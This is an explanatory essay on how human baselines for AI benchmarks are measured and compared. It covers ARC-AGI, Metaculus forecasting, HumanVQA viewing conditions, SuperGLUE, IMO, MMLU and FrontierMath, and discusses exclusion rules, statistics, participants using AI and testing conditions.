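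If each question has only one answer, nobody can tell a hard question from a weak participant. And if the benchmark's makers later drop 150 questions, they have only about 50 answers left to compute a new baseline from. A compromise is to give each person a subset of the questions that overlaps with other people's subsets. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how people will rate foods, uses tastings in which each of 627 panellists rated some of the products in a category, with a design that balanced which products appeared together.

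In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing time a model needs to match a score the expert baseline reached. If the expert took 20 GPU hours and the model takes 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Adding tasks would narrow the interval far more than adding model runs would. Even this interval is too narrow for a claim about experts in general, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled tasks and model runs but treated the experts' results as fixed.

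### Whose answers to leave out

Exclusion rules can turn a good rank into a mediocre one. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd, below the middle, against the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was a frequent forecaster. The larger group includes many people who barely took part, so the smaller one is a better baseline for the skill of people who are trying to win.

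In the ARC-AGI-2 study, Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt only if the participant had looked at a task for more than five seconds, so tasks that people skipped at once don't lower the human score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that participants, who had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, could earn more by giving up quickly on hard tasks than by persisting. This incentive could lower the score, because someone who gave up after 20 seconds counts as having failed. The ARC Prize Foundation has released the testing data, so other researchers can check how much a different cut-off would change the score.

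Studies need exclusion rules for models as well as for human participants. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of TasteVal's eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. They also rescored everyone on the other seven tasks, which gave Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25, so the decision hardly affected the comparison. Treating a refusal as missing data is right for a claim about ability, but a refusal counts as a failure if a laboratory wants to know how much work it can hand over to the model.

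### How the choice of statistic reverses a result

Suppose five equally able people take a 100-question test, each has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and they err independently. A model scores 80%. Whether it has beaten the people depends on how the team combines their answers:

| Human statistic | Expected human score | Model at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 70% | ahead |
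| Best of the five | about 75% | ahead |
| Majority vote | 84% | behind |
| Solved by anyone | 99.8% | behind |

The best person scores 75% purely by luck, since all five are equally able. The expected best score also rises with group size. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 is 1.95 above it. "Better than the best expert" therefore means little unless we know how many experts there were. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

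TasteVal uses the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. With 24 experts and eight tasks, this is the best of about three attempts, which would on average fall around the 75th percentile of similar experts. The model's result is an average over six runs per task, so the comparison somewhat favors the humans, and Opus 5.5 still did better. This is good evidence that it uses experimental computing time more efficiently than most comparable experts on tasks of this kind, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with the best researchers in the field.

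In TasteBench, the best model ranks pairs of foods correctly 66.1% of the time, slightly more often than the median panellist (65.0%). But a quarter of panellists scored 75% or more, and the benchmark's ceiling, estimated from how well two halves of the panel agree, is 82.5%. A press release could accurately say the model beats a typical person, but a food company deciding whether to replace its tasting panel would care more about how far the model falls below the ceiling.

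The ARC Prize Foundation changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 after launching the benchmark, which scores efficiency. The basic formula for each level in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is $(h/a)^2$, where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI took. At first $h$ came from the second-best player, but the foundation found that an early lucky choice could decide who that was, so it switched to the median player. If the second-best player needed 20 actions, the median player 30 and the AI 40, the switch would raise the AI's score on that level from 25% to 56%. The change made little difference in practice because the leading models were scoring below 1% at the time.

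This median covers only the people who completed the level. In one public game, 2 of 12 players reached the end, so the median player did not finish. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The foundation's headline claim that people can solve 100% of the games is also correct, because the foundation kept a game only if at least two people had finished it.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-2's human score

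The disputed 100% for humans on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard comes from the same rule. The 98% listed for the original ARC is a single person's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them.

At least six human scores for ARC-AGI-2 have been reported. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives an estimate of about 53%, eWeek reported an average of 60% at launch, and the other four come from Chollet and colleagues.

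| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 53% or lower | Average success on the 120 semi-private tasks used to rank models |
| 60% | Average given at launch |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidate items, including ones later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts, apparently on the tasks that survived selection |
| 75% | Success rate averaged task by task |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |

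A model that scored 64% would be above three of these human figures and below the other three. *Human baseline surpassed* suggests that the 75% is so much higher than the 53% because it includes the large public training set, which is easier. Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every human figure except the 100%.

The foundation wanted to show that untrained people can solve every task, and two solvers per task is sensible evidence for that, but a task can still pass by chance. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two will solve it and the task will be kept. More than 300 candidate tasks did not reach two solvers, so some of the tasks that were kept probably passed by chance. The foundation also acknowledged in its launch announcement that some tasks are ambiguous by design, so a capable person can give a reasonable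 answer that doesn't match the key.

However, comparing the 100% with a model's score is misleading, because the model has to solve every task alone. Pooling results raises machine scores too. In the 2020 ARC competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one team. The figure of about 53% is the fairest comparison for the leaderboard because it measures individuals on the tasks that the models face, though more persistent participants might have done better.

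### Professionals against bots on the same questions

Metaculus has repeatedly compared ten hand-picked professional forecasters with AI bots. Its design avoids several of the problems above. Both groups forecast the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, because picking them by their results on the shared questions would reward luck. It then combines each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

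In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the pros by 20 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal performance. By spring 2026, the deficit was 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a deficit of 0.26 points, again too small to distinguish from zero. The questions change every season, but the intervals for 2025 and 2026 are so far apart that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

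We still can't say which team is better. The spring interval implies that the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question, so Metaculus would need about 800 questions to show that a gap of 1.25 was real. The interval also accounts only for the choice of questions, not the choice of professionals, and ten others might have done better or worse.

Other statistics make people look much better in the spring forecasts. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins, so the average was nearly level. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot. That result depends on Metaculus' table ranking forecasters by total score, which penalises them for skipping questions. One bot answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. By average score it would have come fifth, behind four professionals, although an average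 over fewer questions is less certain.

Team size also matters. In the summer season, a team of the ten best bots was almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind them. Combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors, but adding weak forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast less accurate.

ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), has drawn a related objection. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare a single model with the median of a whole crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median is harder to match than one typical member's performance. About nine months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that models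 had probably caught up, which made the question less pressing.

### Participants who use AI

Participants recruited online may now ask a chatbot for the answers, or an AI agent may take the whole test. Either pulls the human baseline towards the AI's score and makes people and AI look more alike than they are. Suppose people would score 70% unaided and a model would score 95%. If the model supplies 1% of the answers, the measured baseline is 70.25%, which hardly matters. If it supplies 10%, the baseline is 72.5%, and if it supplies 80%, the baseline is 90%. On a test where models do worse than people, the baseline falls instead.

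The best evidence on how often participants use AI in online studies is fairly reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched chat histories shared by 408 weekly ChatGPT users with 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid participants. Although 68% of these participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions.

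The rate is probably higher for benchmarks. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on studies that took longer and paid more, as human baseline studies often do. About half of the affected submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which most benchmarks test. The researchers also couldn't see workers' use of other chatbots, which three-quarters of them used regularly. However, weekly ChatGPT users may cheat more than the platform's other workers.

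Use was also very uneven, with 5% of workers accounting for 64% of the assisted submissions. A few such workers can distort a small study's average more than a large one's. A random group of nine has a 37% chance of including at least one worker from that 5%. If that person let the model in the example above answer everything, the group's average would rise by almost 3 points, more than the gap between SimpleBench's participants and Claude Fable.

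In surveys of 250 people, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that rates of AI use varied by platform, from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use, but didn't necessarily improve the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can show whether someone composed an answer or entered one already written.

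Participants' use of AI is harder to detect on benchmarks than in ordinary surveys. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Free-text answers distinguished agents from people far better than response times or ratings did, but many benchmarks collect only multiple-choice or short exact answers. Prolific's AI detector doesn't cover these formats, although they appeared in half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. A team could ask participants to explain a few answers in their own words, but newer models may be harder to recognise than the agents that Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested in early 2026.

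Researchers' impressions are a poor substitute for such checks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online, and 44 had noticed some answers written by AI. Most of the 44 judged by writing style, and only five used automated detectors. Researchers also rarely reject suspicious work. In the Prolific data, they paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly forbidding AI.

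Supervised testing in person removes most of the risk but costs more. ARC Prize paid its San Francisco participants about $87 an hour before bonuses, whereas Rilla and colleagues paid £9 an hour on Prolific and got a sample that roughly matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between supervising a few local people and recruiting a much larger, more representative group without supervision.

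## How testing conditions change human scores

A human baseline depends on the testing protocol as well as the population tested. Even the right participants can get very different scores under different protocols, so a model that beats people under one protocol may lose to them under another. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of testing conditions in *HumanVQA* by showing people the same pictures and questions in four ways.

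### Four ways of showing the same picture

In visual question answering, a person or a model sees a picture and answers a question about it. Kang and colleagues took 96 items from each of ten test sets, 960 in all. They reduced each item to two options, the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, so that guessing would score 50% on every test set. A hundred people took the test online and 20 took it in person, answering 240 items each. Another 33 later took a version with the original options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total.

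Each picture stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for the eyes to move, or until the participant chose to go on. Participants read the question before or after seeing the picture. The researchers rotated the conditions so that every item appeared in all four. Online participants matched the size of an on-screen box to a credit card so that pictures appeared at the same physical size on every monitor.

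| Condition | Picture shown | Question first shown | Human accuracy (95% interval) | Models ahead, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | after the picture | 66.9% (65.3–68.7) | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | before | 68.7% (66.9–70.5) | 13 |
| Free viewing | no limit | after | 75.8% (73.9–77.5) | 7 |
| Guided search | no limit | before | 81.0% (79.4–82.5) | 6 |

Kang and colleagues report the first and last counts of models, and the middle two are calculated from the accuracy they list for each model. Seven models scored higher than people who glimpsed the picture but lower than people who knew the question and took their time.

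The 14-point range understates how much more people saw in the easiest condition. If people guess whenever they don't see the answer, the share of items on which they do see it is

$$k=\frac{p-c}{1-c},$$

where $p$ is their accuracy and $c$ the score from guessing. By this estimate, people saw the answer to 34% of the items in a glimpse and 62% under guided search.

Viewing time affected scores more than whether people saw the question or the picture first. Removing the time limit added 8.8 points when the question came after the picture and 12.2 when it came before. Seeing the question first added 5.2 points when people had no time limit, but only 1.8 when they had just a glimpse, and the true effect in that case may be zero. The gap between the hardest and easiest conditions ranged from 7 points on SugarCrepe, a benchmark where people match captions to pictures, to 24 on RealWorldQA, which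 uses everyday scenes.

The models' scores also depend on the testing protocol. Kang and colleagues told the models that generate text to answer with a single letter, and limited most of them to 8 or 10 tokens (word fragments), too few to work through a question in writing. With more room to reason, more than six models might have beaten guided search. When they reduced the detail Qwen2.5-7B received by cutting each picture from 1,280 visual tokens to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, almost as large a change as viewing conditions made to people's scores.

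The four sets of human answers also make it possible to check whether people and models miss the same items. Six of the models are dual encoders, which process the picture before they receive the question. Their mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, but their low accuracy would predict about that much overlap. The strongest of the other fourteen models made mistakes more like those of people who looked at their own pace, and accuracy alone did not explain that overlap.

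Having a model imitate people under each condition doesn't work as a substitute for testing them, though it would be much cheaper. Kang and colleagues tried this with 12 models, telling them, for example, to predict the answers of someone who had seen the picture for 80 milliseconds. The accuracy of the predicted answers varied by at most 3 points across the four conditions, compared with 14 for real people.

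### Restoring the original answer options

Four of the ten benchmarks normally offer more than two options. On 192 items from these benchmarks, restoring the original options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points, depending on the viewing condition. Under guided search, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 57.8%.

Most of that drop probably comes from fewer lucky guesses. With about four options on average, guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The formula above implies that people saw the answer to 47% of these items with two options and 44% with the original options. For free viewing, the estimates are 34% and 35%. People seem to have seen about as much in either format.

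The models did not all follow the same pattern. Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.7% with two options, 8 points ahead of people under guided search, but 51.3% with the original options, more than 6 points behind them. The number of models ahead of people fell from eight to six. Different participants took the two versions, so small changes in rank may mean little, but this difference is unlikely to explain a 14-point swing relative to people. Even when people and models are given the same format, it may favor one over the other.

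### Published scores and the size of the screen

Three of the benchmarks came with a published human score, which Kang and colleagues compare with their own results:

| Benchmark | Published human score | Re-measured, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| V* | 98.95% | 60.6% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% |

The comparison is rough because the published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format, while the new ones cover 96 sampled items with two options. Sampling could account for the difference on Winoground but not for the 38 points on V*. The gaps on V* and MMVP are more puzzling because the format changes should have raised the new scores. The original V* questions often have more than two options, which makes guessing harder. The published MMVP score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right, so people's score on pairs can't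 be higher than their score on single questions.

The display is the most likely explanation for the low human scores on V*, which asks about small details in large pictures. Participants saw pictures between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in. They scored close to 50% on V* in every condition except guided search. On one V* item, 13 of the 14 text-generating models answered correctly, but at most two of five people did in any condition. Kang and colleagues found that V* and two other benchmarks made up only 30% of the test but 76% of the items that the strongest models got right and most people missed under guided search.

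Across all benchmarks, accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with the largest pictures than with the smallest. The display could still be the cause, since the details may have been too small to see even in the largest pictures. Repeating the experiment with zoom would settle this. The gap on MMVP has no such obvious explanation.

People may also not have tried their hardest. With no time limit, they typically looked for about two seconds, and pay of $14 an hour gave them little reason to look longer. Guided search therefore doesn't show the best that people can do. If we use the three published scores instead of the re-measured ones, the human average rises from 81% to about 86%, and four models score higher than people instead of six. Even 86% may be too low, because zoom would probably help on other benchmarks too.

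Kang and colleagues do not fault the earlier studies for the gaps, since those studies used human scores only to show that people could solve the tasks. But of the 101 benchmark papers they audited, only the V* paper gave the screen resolution, so the conditions behind most published scores are unknown.

The researchers recommend guided search as the standard condition, because it is closest to how models take these tests and because participants agreed with one another most in that condition. People and models should have the same items, options and scoring. If a benchmark depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom in or see the picture at full resolution. Otherwise, whoever reports the score should label it as limited by the display. The researchers would keep the 80-millisecond conditions for diagnosing the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

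### Time, pay and instructions in older language tests

Researchers had found similar problems in written tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human baselines for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Specialised models had outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD, and many researchers called this superhuman performance.

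The first version of SQuAD asked workers to mark the shortest passage that answered each question and advised them to finish five questions in two minutes. It then scored people by comparing one worker's answer with the others'. Under exact matching, an answer with one extra word would be marked wrong. The best model led people by 8.3 points. The second version advised a minute per question and took the majority answer from an average of nearly five workers, and the best model's lead was 4.1 points. Both changes probably raised the human score, but the second version also added questions with no answer, so we can't tell how much either change contributed to the smaller lead.

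Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task to $23.75 on six others. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weak human scores. But models also beat people on three of the six best-paid tasks, and nobody gave the same task to workers at different rates. Declerck and colleagues also suspect that pay affected scores on MultiRC, a reading task with an undisclosed rate, because people had an "18.2% human error rate". That figure is 100 minus an F1 score, which combines missed answers and false ones, so it isn't the share of questions people got wrong.

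The amount of practice also varied. On most tasks, workers first practised on 20 or 30 examples and had to pass a threshold to continue. The leading models had been trained specifically for these tasks. ChatGPT, tested without such training, scored below people on all five SuperGLUE tasks for which Declerck and colleagues list its results. On one task, it scored 58% and people scored 100%. ChatGPT was also a different kind of model, so the lack of task-specific training may not explain the whole gap.

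Vague instructions can make a competent person look wrong. In a task called Word-in-Context, people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The annotators, who were not lexicographers and had no dictionary definitions, scored 80%. To see how clear the distinctions were, Declerck and colleagues gave six of the items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. Most participants disagreed with the official answer on three of the six, and only 52% of all answers matched the official ones. Those three items also appear in the paper as examples of doubtful labels, so the experiment confirms that such items exist, but not how common they are.

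Some answer keys contain mistakes. One passage states that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader would be marked wrong on this item, but a model trained on similar items may have learned the annotators' habits and be marked right. Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. When that study kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, people's results improved relative to models' by more than 3 points on average. This may mean that mistakes in the key had hurt people more than models, but removing items people disagree on would favour people even if the key were perfect.

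Declerck and colleagues also object that people answered only part of the test on seven of the ten tasks, and as little as 3% on one. Because the test makers chose those items at random, this mainly makes the human scores less precise rather than unfair. Most tasks also used majority voting, which favours people. Since the errors don't all favour the same side, Declerck and colleagues rightly conclude only that the evidence established neither that models were superhuman nor that people were still better.

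### Getting the best out of people and models

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get the best performance from the people or models they test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, mentions extra time, relevant tools and rewards for good results as ways to do this for people. Without these, the human baseline may be too low, and a model may look more dangerous than it is. A company advertising a model has an incentive to put less effort into eliciting human performance, since a weak human baseline makes its product look better.

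Most benchmark teams work far harder to get good performance from models than from people. Declerck and colleagues recommend training and paying people well enough to match the effort that goes into improving systems. But too little preparation can also lower models' scores. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) reports that models of the time largely matched people when the prompt included worked examples and fell short when it didn't. Without examples, a prompt may not make clear what sort of answer the test requires. People in psychology experiments usually get practice trials for the same reason, so withholding examples from both people and models would treat them equally but test both poorly. The paper still gives some weight to results without examples, because several other studies had found that models' answers depended too little on the instructions.

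Good elicitation can include limits on the aids people use. The human protocol for *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, allows participants three to five hours to work at their own pace, with breaks. They may look up rare words in a translation tool but may not look up answers, use AI or ask anyone for help. A translation tool helps people who can do the reasoning but don't know a word, whereas a search engine could give them the answer. However, the rules depend on participants' honesty, and most people concentrate less well in the fifth hour than in the first.

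### When identical conditions are unfair or meaningless

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to take tests under the same conditions, but they acknowledge that tools raise "thorny issues". If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. Giving people a search engine too makes the conditions more equal, but the test then compares how well people and systems search. Evaluators have to decide which ability to measure before they can decide which tools to allow.

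Some testing conditions apply only to people or only to models. Models, for example, receive text as tokens and never have to make out letters on a page. Instead of trying to match this condition, Burnell and colleagues ask that a system understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They would measure speed separately, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Equal time limits for people and models therefore mean little. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares a model with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, who had five hours for three tasks. The model had one response per run, and there is no known way to convert that into an equivalent number of hours.

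Psychologists who compare animal species have faced this problem for much longer. As *Thinking Animals* puts it, presenting several species with the same task is not necessarily "giving the same test". According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, every animal must be able to perceive the materials and handle the apparatus, and must be motivated enough to take part.

In the HumanVQA experiment, many people probably couldn't see the details in V*. Kang and colleagues excluded one participant who answered in a tenth of a second on average and scored near chance. They also excluded a model that scored 52%, because they couldn't tell whether it had failed to understand the pictures or only to answer in the required form. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes the general problem as a difference between performance and competence, since someone may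 have an ability that the test prevents them from showing. Researchers may overlook handicaps that they wouldn't experience themselves. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a case study to show how a human point of view can bias the interpretation of results.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* asks researchers to match the human and model tests as closely as possible while allowing for the strengths and weaknesses of people and models. These requests conflict if every detail of the tests must match, including how the items are displayed. Researchers can meet both by keeping the items and scoring the same but adapting the presentation so that people and models can each perceive the task and respond to it. For example, a person may need to zoom in, and a model may need a different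 prompt.

Time, teamwork and repeated attempts are harder to settle, because they can change how difficult the task is. The argument intensified in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Human contestants work alone with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how students' results would change if they had days for each problem, computer tools, hints, or permission to work as a team. Their team leader might also submit only the best of six solutions, or withdraw quietly if none was good. Tao thinks some students who might miss a bronze medal under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these changes.

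Several of these changes resemble what AI developers had done. According to a DeepMind statement quoted by Willison, in 2024 people translated the problems into formal language for DeepMind's systems, which then took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 models needed no translation, kept to the students' time limit and had no internet access. But DeepMind's model explored several solutions in parallel, and its instructions included general hints. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl likens the common practice of generating many solutions and choosing the best to letting several students work separately and submit only their best answer. A student with a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt would have an 88% chance with six independent attempts, if someone could always recognise a correct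 solution.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts that these details matter in a competition but disputes how much they change the conclusion. It argues that models can also run in parallel in ordinary use, so this is part of what they can do, and that nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of Tao's changes. The first argument is convincing if the claim is that a model can produce correct proofs for someone who needs them. The second doesn't answer Tao, because "gold medal" compares the model with the contestants, whose scores would rise with his changes.

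Whether humans and models should be tested under the same conditions depends on the claim. To compare how well a contestant and a model reason, evaluators should limit both to one submission without outside help, or compare a model that selects among many attempts with a team that can do the same. To decide whether a person or a model should do a job, evaluators should let each work as it normally would and report what each result cost. For example, a radiologist who zooms in on scans at work should be able to zoom in during the test, even if the model receives the whole scan at a fixed size.

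However, "normal working conditions" can be defined in different ways, and a developer could choose a definition after seeing which one gives the best result. Tao declines to comment on self-reported competition results unless the company disclosed its methods beforehand. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the models used or whether people had helped.

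Evaluators can fix the testing conditions in advance and, where people disagree about what is fair, test under more than one set. In HumanVQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, higher than the human score in each of the four conditions, so its lead doesn't depend on which condition is fairest. InternVL2.5-1B scored 75.9%, which was 9 points ahead of people who glimpsed the picture, level with those who viewed it freely and 5 points behind those who also knew the question.

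## Baselines projected from partial data or expert judgement

Evaluators often can't test the group of people a claim refers to on all the questions the claim covers. They may only have scores for part of the test, for a similar exam, or for people in one country. A baseline projected from these scores can fit the claim better than the scores themselves, but only if the additional assumption used to project it holds.

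### Four ways to project

| Method | Starting data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting a subset to the full test | People's scores on some of the questions | Within each category, the unused questions are about as hard as the used ones |
| Inferring experts' scores from exam percentiles | Results of a real exam | Candidates at the chosen percentile perform like experts, and the benchmark's questions resemble the exam's |
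| Rescaling a sample to a wider population | Scores of one group | The evaluators know how everyone else differs from that group on these questions |
| Asking experts what people would score | Sometimes none | The experts know how well other people would do |

Reweighting and rescaling can use the same arithmetic. The evaluators divide the questions or the people into categories, take the score $s_g$ in each category $g$, and weight it by the category's share $w_g$ of the full test or population:

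$$\hat{s}=\sum_g w_g s_g.$$

Suppose 80% of a sample are students, who average 70% on a test, and the rest average 50%. The sample's average is 66%. If only 10% of the population are students, reweighting the sample to match the population gives a projected average of 52%. That is still too high if the non-students who volunteered were unusually good at tests, because reweighting corrects only for differences between the chosen categories. It also can't estimate the score of a category in which nobody took the test.

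A random subset of questions doesn't need reweighting. For RTE, a SuperGLUE task about whether one sentence follows from another, researchers drew 500 test questions at random and took the majority answer of five annotators on each. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* gives a human score of 93.6%. The margin of error from sampling questions is about 2 points, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how difficult the other questions are.

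The accuracy of experts' estimates is much harder to judge. People who know a subject well often forget how hard it is for others. Researchers can compare past estimates, such as those of how long a task would take a person, with later measurements, but a single guess about a score doesn't include a margin of error.

### MMLU's two human scores

MMLU has one measured human score and one projected score, which are 55 points apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from practice exams and other free online sources. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so the workers probably knew the answers to only about 13% of the questions.

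MMLU's expert score of 89.8% is an estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues made without having experts take the test. Where questions came from real exams, they used the exam's 95th-percentile score, which only 5% of candidates beat. This was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, the source of MMLU's professional medicine questions. Where they had no such figure, they made "an educated guess". They then combined the figures into one estimate for the whole test.

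The paper doesn't separate the subjects with exam data from those with guesses. Many of the figures were probably guesses, since subjects such as global facts, human aging and moral scenarios have no obvious professional exam. If the figures for 30 of the 57 subjects were guesses and averaged 5 points too high, the overall figure would be 2.6 points too high.

The choice of percentile also affects the baseline. Most doctors scored below the 95th percentile on their licensing exams, so a baseline for typical new doctors would be lower than 87%. The 89.8% figure is more like an estimate for a group of specialists, one for each subject, than for one person. Few people, if any, could score that high on the whole test, because a top candidate in medicine is unlikely to be a top candidate in law and accounting too.

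Later in the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treated the estimate as a firm threshold. They rounded it to 90% and called the models "subhuman" in every subject for falling short of it, although their own figure for medicine was 87%. This did no harm in 2020, when the best model averaged 48.9% and scored at most 82.5% in any subject (marketing). GPT-3, at 43.9%, already outscored the crowd workers but had less than half the estimated expert score.

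Small errors in the estimate of expert accuracy began to matter when models approached 90%. In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. If experts were one point better than estimated in 20 of the 57 subjects, they would still have been ahead of the model. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab later pooled the estimate with measured scores, which made it easy to miss that guesswork was involved.

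### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI's 2025 human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of original mathematics problems, is a projection that readers can follow step by step. The benchmark then had 300 problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge even Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about 40 people with exceptional mathematical ability, such as PhDs and undergraduates with very strong competition records. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or get help from outside the team.

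Epoch AI chose the problems to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, where models have a clear advantage. It picked seven general problems that strong undergraduates could attempt and 16 advanced problems in fields the participants knew. It dropped an eighth general problem because one of the participants had written it.

The contest's scoring may have lowered the baseline slightly. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem, one for each general problem, and a bonus point for each of five areas in which they solved at least one problem. The baseline counts only the number of problems solved, so a team that gave up two easy problems to work on a hard one might improve its chance of winning the $1,000 first prize while lowering the human score.

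Teams solved between three and six problems, an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved five, or 22%. Combined, the teams' solutions covered eight different problems, or 35%, including all five that the model solved.

Neither human figure is quite comparable with the model's score. No team had experts in all four advanced fields, so the average is probably lower than a team with full expertise would achieve. The 35% figure is based on up to eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had only one. Extra attempts also raise models' scores. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 rises from 29% with one attempt to 43% with eight. Epoch AI estimated that human performance on the competition problems was between 20% and 30%.

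Epoch AI then projected these results to the full benchmark, which had a different mix of difficulty levels. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the value of each solved problem after reweighting.

| Tier | Competition problems | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark | Points per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 |
| 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 |
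| 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 |

Reweighting raised the team average from 19% to about 30%, and the share of problems solved by at least one team from 35% to 52%. Epoch AI concluded that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath was between 30% and 50%.

### Why the check on o4-mini counts against the projection

Epoch AI could compare o4-mini's projected score with its real one because running a model on a whole benchmark is easy. The same reweighting predicted about 37%, but the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The unadjusted score of 22% was much closer, though perhaps only because two errors cancelled out. The competition had more problems from the hardest tier, but its problems may have been easy for their tiers.

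According to the table, five solved problems give a projected score of 37% only if one is from Tier 1, two are from Tier 2 and two are from Tier 3. The two Tier 2 problems contribute 27 of the 37 points, and if the model had failed one of them, its projected score would have been 23%. With so few problems, the projection has a standard error of roughly 12 points, so chance could easily explain the 18-point miss.

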